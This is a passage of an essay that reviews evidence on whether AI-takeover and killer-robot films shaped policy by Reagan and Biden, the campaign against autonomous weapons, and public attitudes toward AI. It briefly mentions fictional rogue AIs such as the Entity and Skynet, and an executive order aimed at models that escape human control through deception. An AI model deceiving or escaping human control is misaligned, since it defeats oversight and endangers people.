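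Oddly, clips from this film helped the case for punishing hackers. David nearly starts a war, but he is likeable, he is forgiven, and his unconventional thinking saves the world. But a committee that wanted a law against break-ins could show just the break-in scenes. *WarGames and the Refamiliarization of the Hacker* reports that scholars still disagree about the film's lasting image of hackers, which some find troubling and countercultural and others find light-hearted and conservative.

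### Reagan's views on nuclear weapons

In 2018 Weinberg called the film the only one he knew of that affected Reagan's thinking in office. He also told MEL Magazine that it is "just not true" that films influenced Reagan's policies on the Soviet Union or nuclear weapons. These statements seem to conflict, but they can both be right if the film made Reagan dwell on a fear he already had. Weinberg does say that it "reinforced" Reagan's opposition to nuclear weapons.

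Reagan had thought about nuclear command before 1983. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes an accelerated course he took on the subject in November 1981, including a flight on the military's emergency airborne command post. Weinberg also speculates that *WarGames* may have been in the back of Reagan's mind when he walked out of the Reykjavik summit in 1986.

There is better evidence that another film upset Reagan. On 10 October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". The entry, which the Reagan Foundation has published, is stronger evidence than an aide's memory 35 years later because Reagan wrote it at the time. The film has no runaway machine, so if it changed his mind, it did so by showing what nuclear weapons do to people.

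New America makes a much bigger claim about the influence of science-fiction writers. In March 1983, before *WarGames* opened, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against missiles. New America says he took language for his speech directly from the reports of an advisory council on space led by the novelists Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle. Borrowed wording would be strong evidence of influence, and there is no comparable evidence for *WarGames*. But the council sent Reagan policy proposals, so the borrowing would show that he listened to novelists and would be only weak evidence that their novels had any influence.

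### Biden and the Entity

Forty years later, another president, Joe Biden, watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* while relaxing at Camp David one weekend, according to the Associated Press report *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023). The film's villain is the Entity, a rogue AI that sinks a submarine and kills the crew in the opening minutes. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed a long executive order on AI.

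The link between the film and the order comes from Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who watched the film with Biden. Reed said that "if he hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI" before the film, Biden "saw plenty more to worry about". The words "if" and "more" imply that Biden was already concerned, so Reed credits the film only with adding to his worries. A headline saying that Tom Cruise inspired the order would leave out that earlier concern.

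Biden was already working on AI before *Dead Reckoning* opened in July 2023. In June he met civil society groups in San Francisco to discuss it and told them to take as long as they needed. In the months before the order, his cabinet and his science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings, and he questioned technology executives. Boak and O'Brien mention the film once, near the end of a long account of these briefings, as a sign that Biden couldn't get away from the subject even when he was relaxing.

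The order required leading developers to give the government their safety test results. It told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write safety standards, and the Commerce Department to issue guidance on labelling AI-generated content. The labelling provision came about because Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software that could imitate a voice from three seconds of speech. He worried about swindlers calling old people and imitating their relatives.

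The order does resemble the film in one way, since its definition of the powerful models it covered included those that could escape human control through deception, as the Entity does. But hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed a public statement in May 2023 saying that AI could lead to human extinction, so the government could have got the idea without the film.

This makes the case for Biden's film much weaker than the case for Reagan's. Four days after his screening, Reagan asked a question that a general had to answer. Reed says that Biden found the plot worrying, but doesn't describe him asking a question or giving an instruction as a result. The film may well have worried Biden, which would be a real effect on one viewer's feelings, but Reed also had a reason to tell a good story on the day his boss was launching a policy.

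Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he told officials to review what agencies had done under it and to undo anything that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. He could revoke the order without Congress because it was an executive order. Congress had passed its rules against hacking as legislation, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is still the main federal statute on the subject.

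## The Terminator and the campaign against autonomous weapons

*WarGames* helped a few specialists draw attention to a danger they already worried about. Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons accuse the ban's supporters of using *The Terminator* less honestly, to frighten people about weapons they would otherwise judge calmly.

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Bächle and Bareis, *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, 2025). In November 2012 the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*, a report on trends in military robotics and what they meant for the laws of war. In April 2013 it and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted to ban such weapons before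 any army had them.

Gregory McNeal accused campaigners of scaremongering even before the campaign's launch. The politics blog Duck of Minerva quotes his complaint in Forbes that Human Rights Watch was "using scare tactics to simplify and amplify messages". He was making a claim about what campaigners did and assuming that the phrase "killer robots" makes people more afraid. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, investigated both the claim and the assumption.

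### How the campaign got its name

Carpenter's *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) draws on interviews with leading campaigners and her observation of their events. She had already told much of the story in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), where she argues that the press brought up the films first. By 2007 journalists writing about military robots were referring to *The Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica*, a television series about a war with robots called Cylons.

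The scientists who raised the alarm were worried about whether robots could follow the laws of war. In 2008 the roboticist Noel Sharkey told reporters that these laws require soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians, and that he could see no way for a robot to do it. He co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, whose mission statement doesn't mention science fiction. But disarmament organisations turned down the committee's request for help because they were afraid that people would dismiss the subject as science fiction, or accuse them of whipping up fears from Hollywood.

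Takeover films made campaigners hesitate. This is the films' clearest effect in the dispute, and the opposite of the one McNeal had in mind. Carpenter's evidence is partly what campaigners told her afterwards, but the earliest statement on autonomous weapons by any of these organisations supports it. The statement includes a defensive line saying that "some may dismiss" the weapons as science fiction.

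When the organisations took up the cause, they chose the name they had been nervous about, "killer robots". Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, explained the choice by citing the *Game of Thrones* character Tyrion Lannister's lesson that "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor." He thought it effective to mention science fiction once and then move on to real weapons. Campaigners also told Carpenter that the label was aimed mainly at the media, and she thinks it worked.

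### Who mentioned the films in Geneva

Governments first discussed autonomous weapons at a United Nations meeting of experts in May 2014, with delegates from 87 countries. Carpenter, who attended, reports that no campaigner mentioned *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* in the debate. The speakers who brought up science fiction were defending the weapons and wanted to make the campaign look hysterical. Nils Melzer, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, began his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" rather than "demonizing" the weapons. Meanwhile, the Wall Street Journal ran a headline announcing "Judgment Day" for killer robots above a still from *RoboCop*.

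The campaigners talked with diplomats and military lawyers about "meaningful human control" and about proportionality, the rule against causing civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, said it had denied in its first press release that it was talking about the Terminator, and had to keep repeating the denial.

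Carpenter calls the charge of scaremongering "specious", so she is hardly neutral, and her own bibliography suggests that the campaign was a little less restrained than she says. It lists two 2014 articles by Wareham, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Carpenter points out that newspaper editors usually choose such headlines, but the first article appeared on the campaign's own website, in the month that a remake of *RoboCop* reached cinemas. Still, using a new film to get attention is not the same as arguing that robots will rise up. A delegate from any of the 87 countries could also have contradicted what Carpenter reports about the meeting.

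Military officers used the films too. ICDS's *On Science Fiction and Warfare* (2018) quotes Sir Andrew Pulford as saying, while he was head of the Royal Air Force, that "a Terminator 2-type world" in which machines decide for themselves was "undoubtedly coming". Journalists used the films to attract readers, opponents of a ban used them to discredit its supporters, and campaigners used them mostly in their campaign's name and in repeated denials.

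### Testing the label on 1,000 Americans

In May 2013 Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans through the polling firm YouGov to find out whether the label frightens people. Some 55% opposed autonomous weapons, with nearly 40% of the sample strongly opposed, and 53% supported the campaign for a ban. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* adds that opposition was strongest on the far left and the far right, and concentrated among the highly educated, the well informed and the military. One wouldn't expect these groups to be the most easily scared by a film.

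The survey randomly assigned respondents to different wordings of two questions. The first question asked how they felt about leaving targeting decisions to machines. Half of them read it in dry military language about "weapons", and the other half read about "lethal robots". The second question asked for their view of the campaign, which it called either "the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons". The small differences in the answers fell within the margin of error.

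Kevin Young and Carpenter published a fuller analysis in 2018, which they summarise for Good Authority. They were responding to a worry that the scholar Ed Finn had just repeated in the New York Times, that stories about killer robots distort decisions about AI. They again found no significant effect of the wording, even after adjusting for other influences on people's attitudes. They also tested the effect of question order. The survey asked people which films and series they had seen from a list of popular titles, several of which featured killer robots. Half the sample answered this question before the ones about weapons and half answered it afterwards. If thinking about *The Terminator* makes people more hostile to autonomous weapons, those who had just read the list should have been more opposed, but over the whole sample they were not significantly more opposed.

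"Not significantly" does not rule out a modest effect. *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), from the University of Massachusetts, gives a margin of error of 3.6 points for the full sample of 1,000 people. For a comparison between two halves of the sample, the margin roughly doubles to about 7 points, so the survey would probably have missed an increase in opposition from 53% to 57% caused by the words "killer robots". But most people opposed the weapons whichever wording they read, so the label can't have created the majority. McNeal's complaint would hold only if the effect were much larger than 4 points, and the survey gives good reason to think it isn't.

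These results are much weaker evidence about the films themselves. Everybody in the sample lived in a country where *The Terminator* had been famous for nearly thirty years, so someone could picture a metal skeleton even when the question about weapons was dryly worded. The order test compared people who had just been thinking about films with people who hadn't, but it showed neither group a film. If cultivation works over decades, as its supporters believe, it would have affected both groups equally, and the test would not have detected it.

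Paul Scharre led the working group behind the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons. In a passage from his book *Army of None*, quoted in an ICDS article, he wonders whether people would fear these weapons if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. Answering that would require a control group of Americans who grew up without the films. The ICDS article presents science fiction's influence on public opinion as certain, but its evidence is mainly that science fiction comes up in every conversation its author has about weapons technology, and that people usually mention the Terminator. They might do so because the films frightened them or simply because the Terminator is the best-known example.

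Respondents hardly mentioned films when explaining their views. Most opponents of the weapons gave moral reasons, such as the need for human judgement and for somebody to be accountable for mistakes, and some feared that a tyrant could use the machines. Carpenter concludes that people find killer robots frightening because the robots would kill people. That is a sensible reading of the answers, though few people could say which of their moral convictions came from films. In an earlier post, *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, Carpenter (2013) asked why everyone remembers the story of the robot uprising when American films and series contain many kinds of armed robot, including some that behave well. She suspected that people pick that story because they are already uneasy about machines that kill.

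### The heavy viewers

Young and Carpenter did find an effect among people who had seen a lot of science fiction. These people were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and even more so if the survey had asked them about films first.

The difference between heavy viewers and everyone else is only a correlation, and people who already distrusted machines may have watched more of these films. The effect of question order is better evidence that something in the survey changed answers, because the heavy viewers who saw the list of films first were chosen at random.

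That still doesn't show that years of watching films made them sensitive to the reminder. Heavy viewers differ from other people in many ways, and any of these could explain why the order mattered to them. For example, a fan who has just ticked off twelve films may guess what the survey is about and answer as a fan. A small technical problem is that half the sample reported their viewing after answering questions about lethal robots, which may have jogged their memories of robot films. The two groups of heavy viewers might therefore differ slightly.

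The small size of the group is a bigger problem. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 respondents counted as heavy viewers, 50 in each half. The margin of error for the difference between the halves would be about 20 points. A real effect of 10 points would usually go undetected, and a statistically significant estimate would have to be at least about 20 points, so it would probably exaggerate the real effect. Researchers can use a small subgroup to decide what to study next, but not to reliably estimate the size of an effect.

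Carpenter described the same design in a 2014 essay and reported that neither having seen *The Terminator* nor the order of the questions made a significant difference. The 2018 analysis appears to use the same survey. The two results are compatible, since one concerns a single film that many people have seen and the other concerns people who have seen many such films. But researchers who regroup respondents in existing data have more chances to find an effect by luck. A new survey that included several hundred heavy viewers, with "heavy" defined in advance, would settle whether the 2018 result holds.

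Young and Carpenter conclude only that films may influence fans and have no measurable effect on everyone else. Most later work does not focus on the label. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that American support for these weapons in experiments depends on the context. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, treats the objection to machines making life-and-death decisions as a principle people hold for its own sake.

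### Slaughterbots

The Terminator was also a problem for the campaign because it doesn't resemble the weapons at issue. Intagliata's *Should Robots Have a License to Kill?* opens with Arnold Schwarzenegger's line "I'll be back" and quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh as saying "We are not talking about Terminator", but about much simpler technologies, many already under development.

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, tried to offer a better picture of autonomous weapons. It made a short film, *Slaughterbots*, with Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, and campaigners showed it to delegates at the UN talks in Geneva. Longreads describes a seven-minute film about a palm-sized drone that carries three grams of explosive. In a demonstration, the drone recognises a mannequin's face, dives at it and leaves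 a small hole in its forehead. In the news reports that follow, swarms of the drones kill US senators and student protesters, selecting them by facial recognition and social media data. At the end Russell tells viewers that the technologies already exist and only need to be combined and shrunk.

The drones in *Slaughterbots* never disobey anyone or want anything, so the film isn't an AI takeover story. They are dangerous because they work equally well for whoever gets hold of them, and anyone with enough money can buy a crate. Skynet, by contrast, takes the decision to kill away from the generals. *Slaughterbots* is meant literally and would make little sense as a story about anything except weapons.

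Scharre disliked it. In December 2017 he attacked the film in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, and CNAS (2017), the Washington think tank where he works, reprinted an extract. He said that its "slick production quality" helps to "gloss over its leaps of logic", and that it is "very much science fiction". This is an accusation of transportation, in which viewers are too absorbed to argue back. He accepted that small lethal drones were feasible, but thought the story depended on four further assumptions:

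1. Governments will mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction.
2. Nobody will have an effective defence against them.
3. Governments won't be able to keep them away from terrorists.
4. Terrorists will be able to carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Russell replied in the same magazine in January 2018, with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. They mainly argued that a weapon that needs no human supervision lets a few people launch as many as they can afford, so a large enough stock of cheap ones amounts to a weapon of mass destruction. They said they had turned to film because, after they had written letters, briefed officials and spoken at conferences, they still heard senior defence officials dismiss the risk. The officials' experts thought "the Skynet thing" was unlikely, although the warning had nothing to do with Skynet. The four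 hoped to follow the example of *The Day After*, the television film about nuclear war that depressed Reagan in 1983.

If their account of those officials is right, the *Terminator* films had harmed the campaign, because the officials thought they already knew what the worry was, found it silly, and stopped listening. This is only an anecdote from people with a film to defend, but it fits the earlier refusal of the disarmament organisations and Melzer's slide.

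Both sides had a point. A treaty binds only governments, so a ban would help a great deal against attacks like those in the film if the drones came from factories, but much less if terrorists could build them from hobby parts. Russell and his allies believed they would come from factories. In a 2015 open letter, thousands of AI researchers predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for every army to mass-produce and therefore certain to reach the black market.

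Events that winter supported both sides. In his last contribution to the exchange, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) noted that several non-state groups had launched "saturation attacks with drones" within a few weeks, which weakened his own fourth objection. In one attack that January, thirteen home-made drones flew at two Russian bases in Syria. Russia said it had shot down or taken control of all of them, which would support his view that defences exist, at least for a military base, though a student protest has no air defence.

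Scharre had also come to think the argument was only partly about engineering. In the extract CNAS (2018) published, he says people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about how things will turn out, because they expect different things from politics and institutions. A seven-minute film can show convincingly that a small drone could kill someone, but it can do little to show that an army would buy ten million of them or fail to guard them. Viewers who find the drone plausible may accept the rest without noticing.

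### What the film changed

Millions of people watched *Slaughterbots* online, but there is no known before-and-after survey of those viewers or of the delegates in Geneva. The talks show no change that only the film could explain, since governments had been meeting on the subject since 2014 and continued to meet. Russell's group could point to *The Day After* because Reagan described in his diary how it made him feel, but nobody has produced a similar diary entry by a diplomat about *Slaughterbots*.

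The film did not end the accusation of scaremongering. A Heritage Foundation critic of the ban begins *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided* by describing the film's swarms of drones, then asks whether this is "the trailer for a new science fiction blockbuster movie". The foundation is a conservative think tank. The campaigners had left out the metal skeleton, the rebellion and the talking computer, but opponents still called the film science fiction. Perhaps any film about a weapon that doesn't exist yet will get this response, however plausible the weapon is.

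In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2022 article in Issues in Science and Technology, Russell calls "killer robots" a common but misleading name and says that some current conflicts already involve autonomous weapons. Three years later, Bächle and Bareis say that fully autonomous weapons "completely beyond human control" are still largely a conceptual possibility. The two claims describe different things. A drone that finds and attacks a target without further orders meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, even though a person launched it and chose where to send it. Anyone who expects an autonomous weapon to resemble the Terminator will go on thinking that none exist, and that belief helps governments that would rather not negotiate.

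By early October 2026, after twelve years of discussion at the United Nations, governments had not agreed on a treaty on autonomous weapons. The expert group in Geneva, which works by consensus, is due to report to a review conference in November.

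## Surveys and experiments on people who watch science fiction

Young and Carpenter surveyed Americans about weapons, while other researchers have asked people about AI in general. Many of them were testing whether science fiction affects how the public sees AI, which experts already take for granted. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts named science fiction as the most powerful influence on public views of AI, and they cited *The Terminator* most often.

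### How familiar the films are

Most Americans have seen at least one film about AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which 19% of respondents had seen none of several such films, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. It also cites a survey by Blumberg in which 58% of respondents said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. That figure combines all three sources, so it is weak evidence about films.

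In July 2019, Kelley and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries and distinguished between their sources of information about AI. Respondents said they had learned about AI from social media (45%), television reports (42%), films or television shows (40%), articles (32%), and family and friends (31%). Only 13% mentioned using products that contain AI. The survey took place more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. People who now use chatbots have first-hand experience to compare with the films, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to the present.

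The same survey asked what feelings AI brought to mind. About 30% of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and France gave a worried answer, compared with 14% in South Korea, 11% in Nigeria and 9% in India. Kelley and colleagues note that this fits the claim that Western media dwell on the threats, but they also cite research finding that the New York Times had been more optimistic than pessimistic about AI. Comparing countries can't separate the effect of films from that of newspapers or wealth, and people on Indian survey panels are known for giving agreeable answers.

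In *Scary Robots*, a British survey published in 2019, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked people about eight common hopes and fears about AI. For each one, they asked whether people had heard of it in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it and whether they thought it would come true. Of the 1,078 respondents, only the 85% who had heard of AI got these questions.

| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
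|---|---|---|---|
| Make people over-reliant and replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Let computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Please people so well that they prefer it to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Improve medicine so much that people live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
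| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Enhance bodies until people are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

The third row is the closest to a takeover story, and a large share of people, 45%, were concerned about it. But the best-known scenarios weren't the most worrying, as they would be if stories frightened people simply by being well known. Few people had heard that we might come to prefer AI to human company, yet it worried slightly more people than the idea of computers becoming more powerful than us. Across the eight rows, the number of people who had heard of a scenario was almost unrelated to the number concerned about it, but fairly strongly related to the number who thought it likely. Repetition may make a scenario seem more plausible without making it more frightening, although people may also just talk more about things that already look likely.

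Cave and colleagues also asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. A quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and two named *The Terminator*. Films could still be part of the reason so many people thought of robots, even if they had no film in mind when they answered, since film-makers usually give AI a body.

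### The same Americans, six months apart

The best survey evidence on viewing comes from a panel survey reported in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022). The National Opinion Research Center conducted the survey, questioning a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn.

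In March, the interviewers asked people for the first thing that came to mind about AI. The most common answer by far was robots. Science fiction came up in 203 answers (11%), far more often than in Britain, probably because giving a first association differs from describing AI to a friend. Only 35 people, fewer than 2% of the sample, named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Another 56 said that AI would take over or end the world.

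Brewer and colleagues asked people about developing AI, funding AI research and banning AI, and averaged the three answers into a score from 0 (strongly opposed) to 4 (strongly supportive). People who had earlier expressed a "Pandora's box" idea scored about a quarter of a point lower than otherwise similar people, and those who had expressed a "social progress" idea scored 0.4 points higher. People who had mentioned science fiction scored about the same as everyone else, although many of them named menacing machines and only a few named friendly ones, such as Data in *Star Trek*.

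Brewer and colleagues also looked at how often people watched science fiction. In March, viewers were no more hostile to AI than non-viewers. The researchers then compared people who had the same attitude in March and were alike in party, religion, education and so on, and asked whether those who watched more had moved up or down by autumn. Among the 1,017 people in this analysis, viewing made no detectable difference. The estimate is fairly precise: by a rough calculation from the published figures, people who watched science fiction nearly every day ended up somewhere between 0.1 points below and 0.2 points above those who hardly watched any. Following technology news was associated with a rise of 0.3 points.

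The average combines two groups of fans who moved in opposite directions. The relation between viewing and attitudes depended on whether people followed technology news and how often they talked about technology. Statisticians call this kind of dependence an interaction. The table gives the predicted scores for the autumn.

| Among people who | Groups compared | Support for AI (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
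| never follow technology news | non-viewers and regular viewers of science fiction | 2.33 and 2.40 |
| regularly follow technology news | non-viewers and regular viewers of science fiction | 2.30 and 2.89 |
| don't watch science fiction | those who never talk about technology and those who often do | 2.59 and 2.48 |
| regularly watch science fiction | those who never talk about technology and those who often do | 2.65 and 1.77 |

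Brewer and colleagues had predicted the pattern in the first two rows. They had counted themes in 114 American news stories from those months and found the social progress frame in 55% and the Pandora's box frame in 33%. They suggest that fans who read such stories learn to see the helpful machines in films as realistic and the murderous ones as exaggerated. They had made no prediction about how watching science fiction would combine with talking about technology. After seeing the results, they suggested that menacing machines make better conversation than helpful ones, so fans who talk a lot keep going over the frightening films.

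That is plausible, but the survey asked only how often people talked about "new kinds of technology", so we don't know whether these fans were discussing AI or everyday products such as phones and televisions. The numbers also look more dramatic than they should because they are predictions for people at the extremes. The average respondent watched science fiction only a few times a month, and few can have been at the top of both scales. All the interactions together explained less than one percentage point of the variation in attitudes, and Brewer and colleagues warn against overstating them.

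The two patterns also offset each other, because people who read technology news every day probably talk about technology too. The published coefficients imply that a daily viewer who does both nearly every day would score about 0.2 points below a non-viewer with the same habits, a gap probably too small to distinguish from zero. Only fans who talked about technology constantly and hardly ever read about it turned sharply against AI, and there are probably few of them.

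### Fans who like the technology

Later surveys suggest that people who watch science fiction are, if anything, keener on new technology than other people. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues surveyed 1,035 Americans about AI image generators for *Artists or art thieves?* (2025). Those who watched more science fiction were more likely both to support AI art and to believe that the generators would take jobs. A survey that measured only one of these attitudes would not have shown that mix of support and worry.

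In February 2024 the survey firm Qualtrics asked 1,015 American adults about uploading a human mind to a computer and about terraforming, which means changing another planet so that people can live on it. People who watched more science fiction were more in favour of developing both technologies, even though television has shown mind uploading going badly. In one episode of the series *Black Mirror*, a man keeps uploaded minds prisoner as servants, and in another an uploaded mind is electrocuted over and over.

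The same survey measured transportation by asking viewers how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt in science fiction. The more immersed they were, the more they supported terraforming and the more likely they thought both technologies were. Immersion was not linked to support for mind uploading. This is weak evidence that transportation changes attitudes, partly because respondents who didn't watch science fiction scored zero for immersion, so the measure partly separates viewers from non-viewers. The survey also questioned people only once, so the attitudes may have come first. People who already want to live on Mars may choose to watch stories about it.

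Hours of viewing are a crude measure, since two people can watch the same film and take different things from it. In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) asked people what they believed about both AI on screen and real AI. They ran focus groups and an online survey, which drew 1,222 responses, and described the American public's knowledge of AI as patchy. People's beliefs about AI on screen were correlated with their beliefs about real AI. This could be because people learn about AI from films, or because people who fear AI notice the frightening machines in films and remember them better.

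*Optimus Primed* found less of a connection. The film robots people could recall had little to do with their ideas of what a robot is or how it works. Feelings about the characters may matter more. The results suggest that people who have sympathised with many robots on screen carry some of that sympathy over when they judge a real one.

### Experiments with pictures, films and dystopias

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and Paintsil ran an experiment within a representative online survey of Americans. Respondents read a text that presented AI either as social progress or as a Pandora's box. Some also saw a picture of a virtual assistant, a personal robot or a menacing film AI such as Skynet.

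In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, people who had read about social progress supported AI more than people who had read about Pandora's box. The pictures had no effect by themselves, but they seemed to matter in combination with the text. According to Brewer and colleagues, support was highest when a hopeful text came with a friendly picture, and lowest when a frightening text came with a menacing one. This comes close to testing the effect of a newspaper putting a metal skull above an article on AI. The skull alone does little, but it may make an alarming article slightly more alarming. Someone should repeat the experiment before relying on that, because with so many combinations of text and picture, one is bound to come out lowest.

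A picture of Skynet has no plot, so the experiment didn't test the effect of being absorbed in a story. For *Meaning Through Fiction* (2016), Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch one of two full-length films from 2012. *Robot and Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief with failing memory who befriends the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about journalists who interview a man building a time machine, and has no robots. The students filled in a questionnaire straight afterwards and another about 16 days later. The analysis covered the 56 who completed both and hadn't already seen or heard of either film.

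Students who had watched *Robot and Frank* had a much clearer idea of what a humanoid robot could do for an old person. The difference was a full point on a five-point scale, and it remained at the second questionnaire. Few studies of this kind check whether an effect lasts. But the scale largely measured whether students remembered the film, because one of the statements they rated was "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people", and they had just watched a robot do such chores.

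The film did not make the students detectably more willing to use a robot. Appel and colleagues instead emphasise an indirect route. Students with a clearer idea of the robots found them easier to reconcile with their own principles, and students who felt that way were more willing to use one. But only the film was assigned at random. The later links are correlations, and a student who already liked robots would score high on all of them. The study also had too few students to rule out a direct effect. Its results are compatible with anything from a drop in willingness of a third of a point to a rise of nearly two-thirds.

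The students found the two films equally absorbing, and those who were more absorbed in *Robot and Frank* were no more affected by it. This is weak evidence against transportation, though 56 people are too few to settle the question.

*Robot and Frank* is also close to the opposite of a takeover story, because its robot is helpful and the thief grows fond of it. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that stories in which human hubris leads to a dangerous technology might produce more negative attitudes. They also suggest that a clearer idea of a technology can put people off it.

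Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, tested how dystopian fiction affects political attitudes. In three experiments, they found that it made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Contrary to conventional wisdom, they found no evidence that it made people distrust government or feel powerless.

So fiction can change an attitude that nobody was worrying about without changing the expected one. A takeover story might likewise leave people's fear of AI unchanged but alter their view of what someone may do about it, such as wrecking a data centre. None of the viewer surveys described so far would have detected this, because they measured support for or fear of a technology, not which actions against it people would excuse.

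### Is there a general effect on viewers?

These studies give little support to the claim that takeover films make viewers in general more hostile to AI. Brewer and colleagues found no such link, either when they compared people at one time or when they followed the same people over six months. The surveys about image generators and mind uploading suggest the opposite. The main exception is Young and Carpenter's study, in which heavy viewers were more opposed to autonomous weapons, but its questions were about machines built to kill.

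Viewers may also discount what they see in science fiction. Appel and colleagues describe experiments by David Rapp and others in which people later used information from a story to answer questions about the real world. They did this even when the story was fantastical, but less than when it had an ordinary setting.

In 2020 American news presented AI as progress more often than as a danger, yet the public's first thoughts were of danger more often than progress (13% against 9%). Films don't seem to explain the difference, because science fiction fans would then have been the most likely to think of Pandora's box, and they weren't. People who followed technology news thought of it more often.

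A better defence is that these surveys lacked a proper comparison group for the fans. The "non-viewers" in the 2020 panel watched science fiction less than a few times a month. Most of them had presumably seen *The Terminator* or something like it, since four out of five Americans had seen at least one of the films on the CBS list. As with the survey on killer robots, comparing fans with non-fans won't reveal an effect that has already reached everyone.

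The surveys also lump all science fiction together. Suppose half of the regular viewers mostly watch takeover films and lose 0.2 points of support for AI, while the other half watch *Star Trek* and gain 0.2. The average would stay the same, so a researcher would report no effect even though every viewer's support had changed. This could well happen, because the genre contains plenty of both kinds of story. Researchers could easily check by asking people which films they watch.

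Either of these defences would allow the claim to be true, but neither is evidence for it. The studies make it unlikely that people who watch more science fiction fear AI more, but they are quite compatible with an effect that is specific to takeover stories, or one that everyone has already undergone.

### What a better experiment would need

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to a takeover story and then measured their beliefs about AI weeks later. Appel and colleagues came closest, and their design would need only a few changes to do this.

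The first is the film. One group would watch a takeover story, preferably a little-known one, since viewers in 2026 would already have ideas about *The Terminator*. A second group would watch an equally tense film without a machine in it, such as a kidnapping thriller. Without this comparison, general tension caused by the takeover film might be mistaken for fear of AI. A third group could watch a film about a friendly robot, to test whether the two kinds of story have opposite effects on attitudes that cancel out.

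The sample would also have to be much bigger. Attitudes to AI in the 2020 panel varied by about 0.9 points from person to person. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points between two groups, researchers would need about 325 people in each at the second questionnaire. If the same share of people dropped out between questionnaires as in the panel, they would have to start with about 525 in each group. With about 28 people in each group, Appel and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 points or more, and a single film is very unlikely to have an effect that large.

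The second questionnaire matters because a film's effect could fade or grow after people leave the cinema. Fright may wear off by the next morning, but in a 2007 study of fictional stories, Appel and Tobias Richter found that the stories became more persuasive over time. One possible reason is that people remember a claim for longer than they remember that it came from a story. An experiment that stopped on the first evening could therefore overestimate or underestimate the lasting effect.

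Researchers should also preregister the study by publishing their predictions and planned analysis before they collect any data, so that they can't search the audience afterwards for a group whose attitudes the film seems to have changed. Two good predictions would be that the film affects talkative fans, like those in Brewer and colleagues' study, and heavy viewers, like those in Young and Carpenter's.

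Surveys tend to combine beliefs that they should measure separately. Someone might leave a takeover film thinking a machine revolt is more likely, but no more worried about the AI his bank uses. He might want the government to step in, or conclude that nothing can be done. Cave and colleagues found that 62% of their respondents felt unable to influence how AI develops, and some thought its development would continue whatever anyone did. A story could add to that feeling of powerlessness without changing anyone's opinion of the technology.

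Even a very good trial of this kind couldn't show how people's first takeover stories affected them. For that, researchers would have to start with children who haven't seen any and follow them for years, recording what they watch and what they come to believe.

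## Why bad AI futures are easier to describe than good ones

A survey of support for AI can't show whether people can picture a future with it. Someone could watch takeover films for years without becoming more hostile to AI, yet still have only films to draw on when imagining the year 2100. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) looked for this kind of influence by interviewing 60 undergraduates in Budapest.

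### Sixty interviews in Budapest

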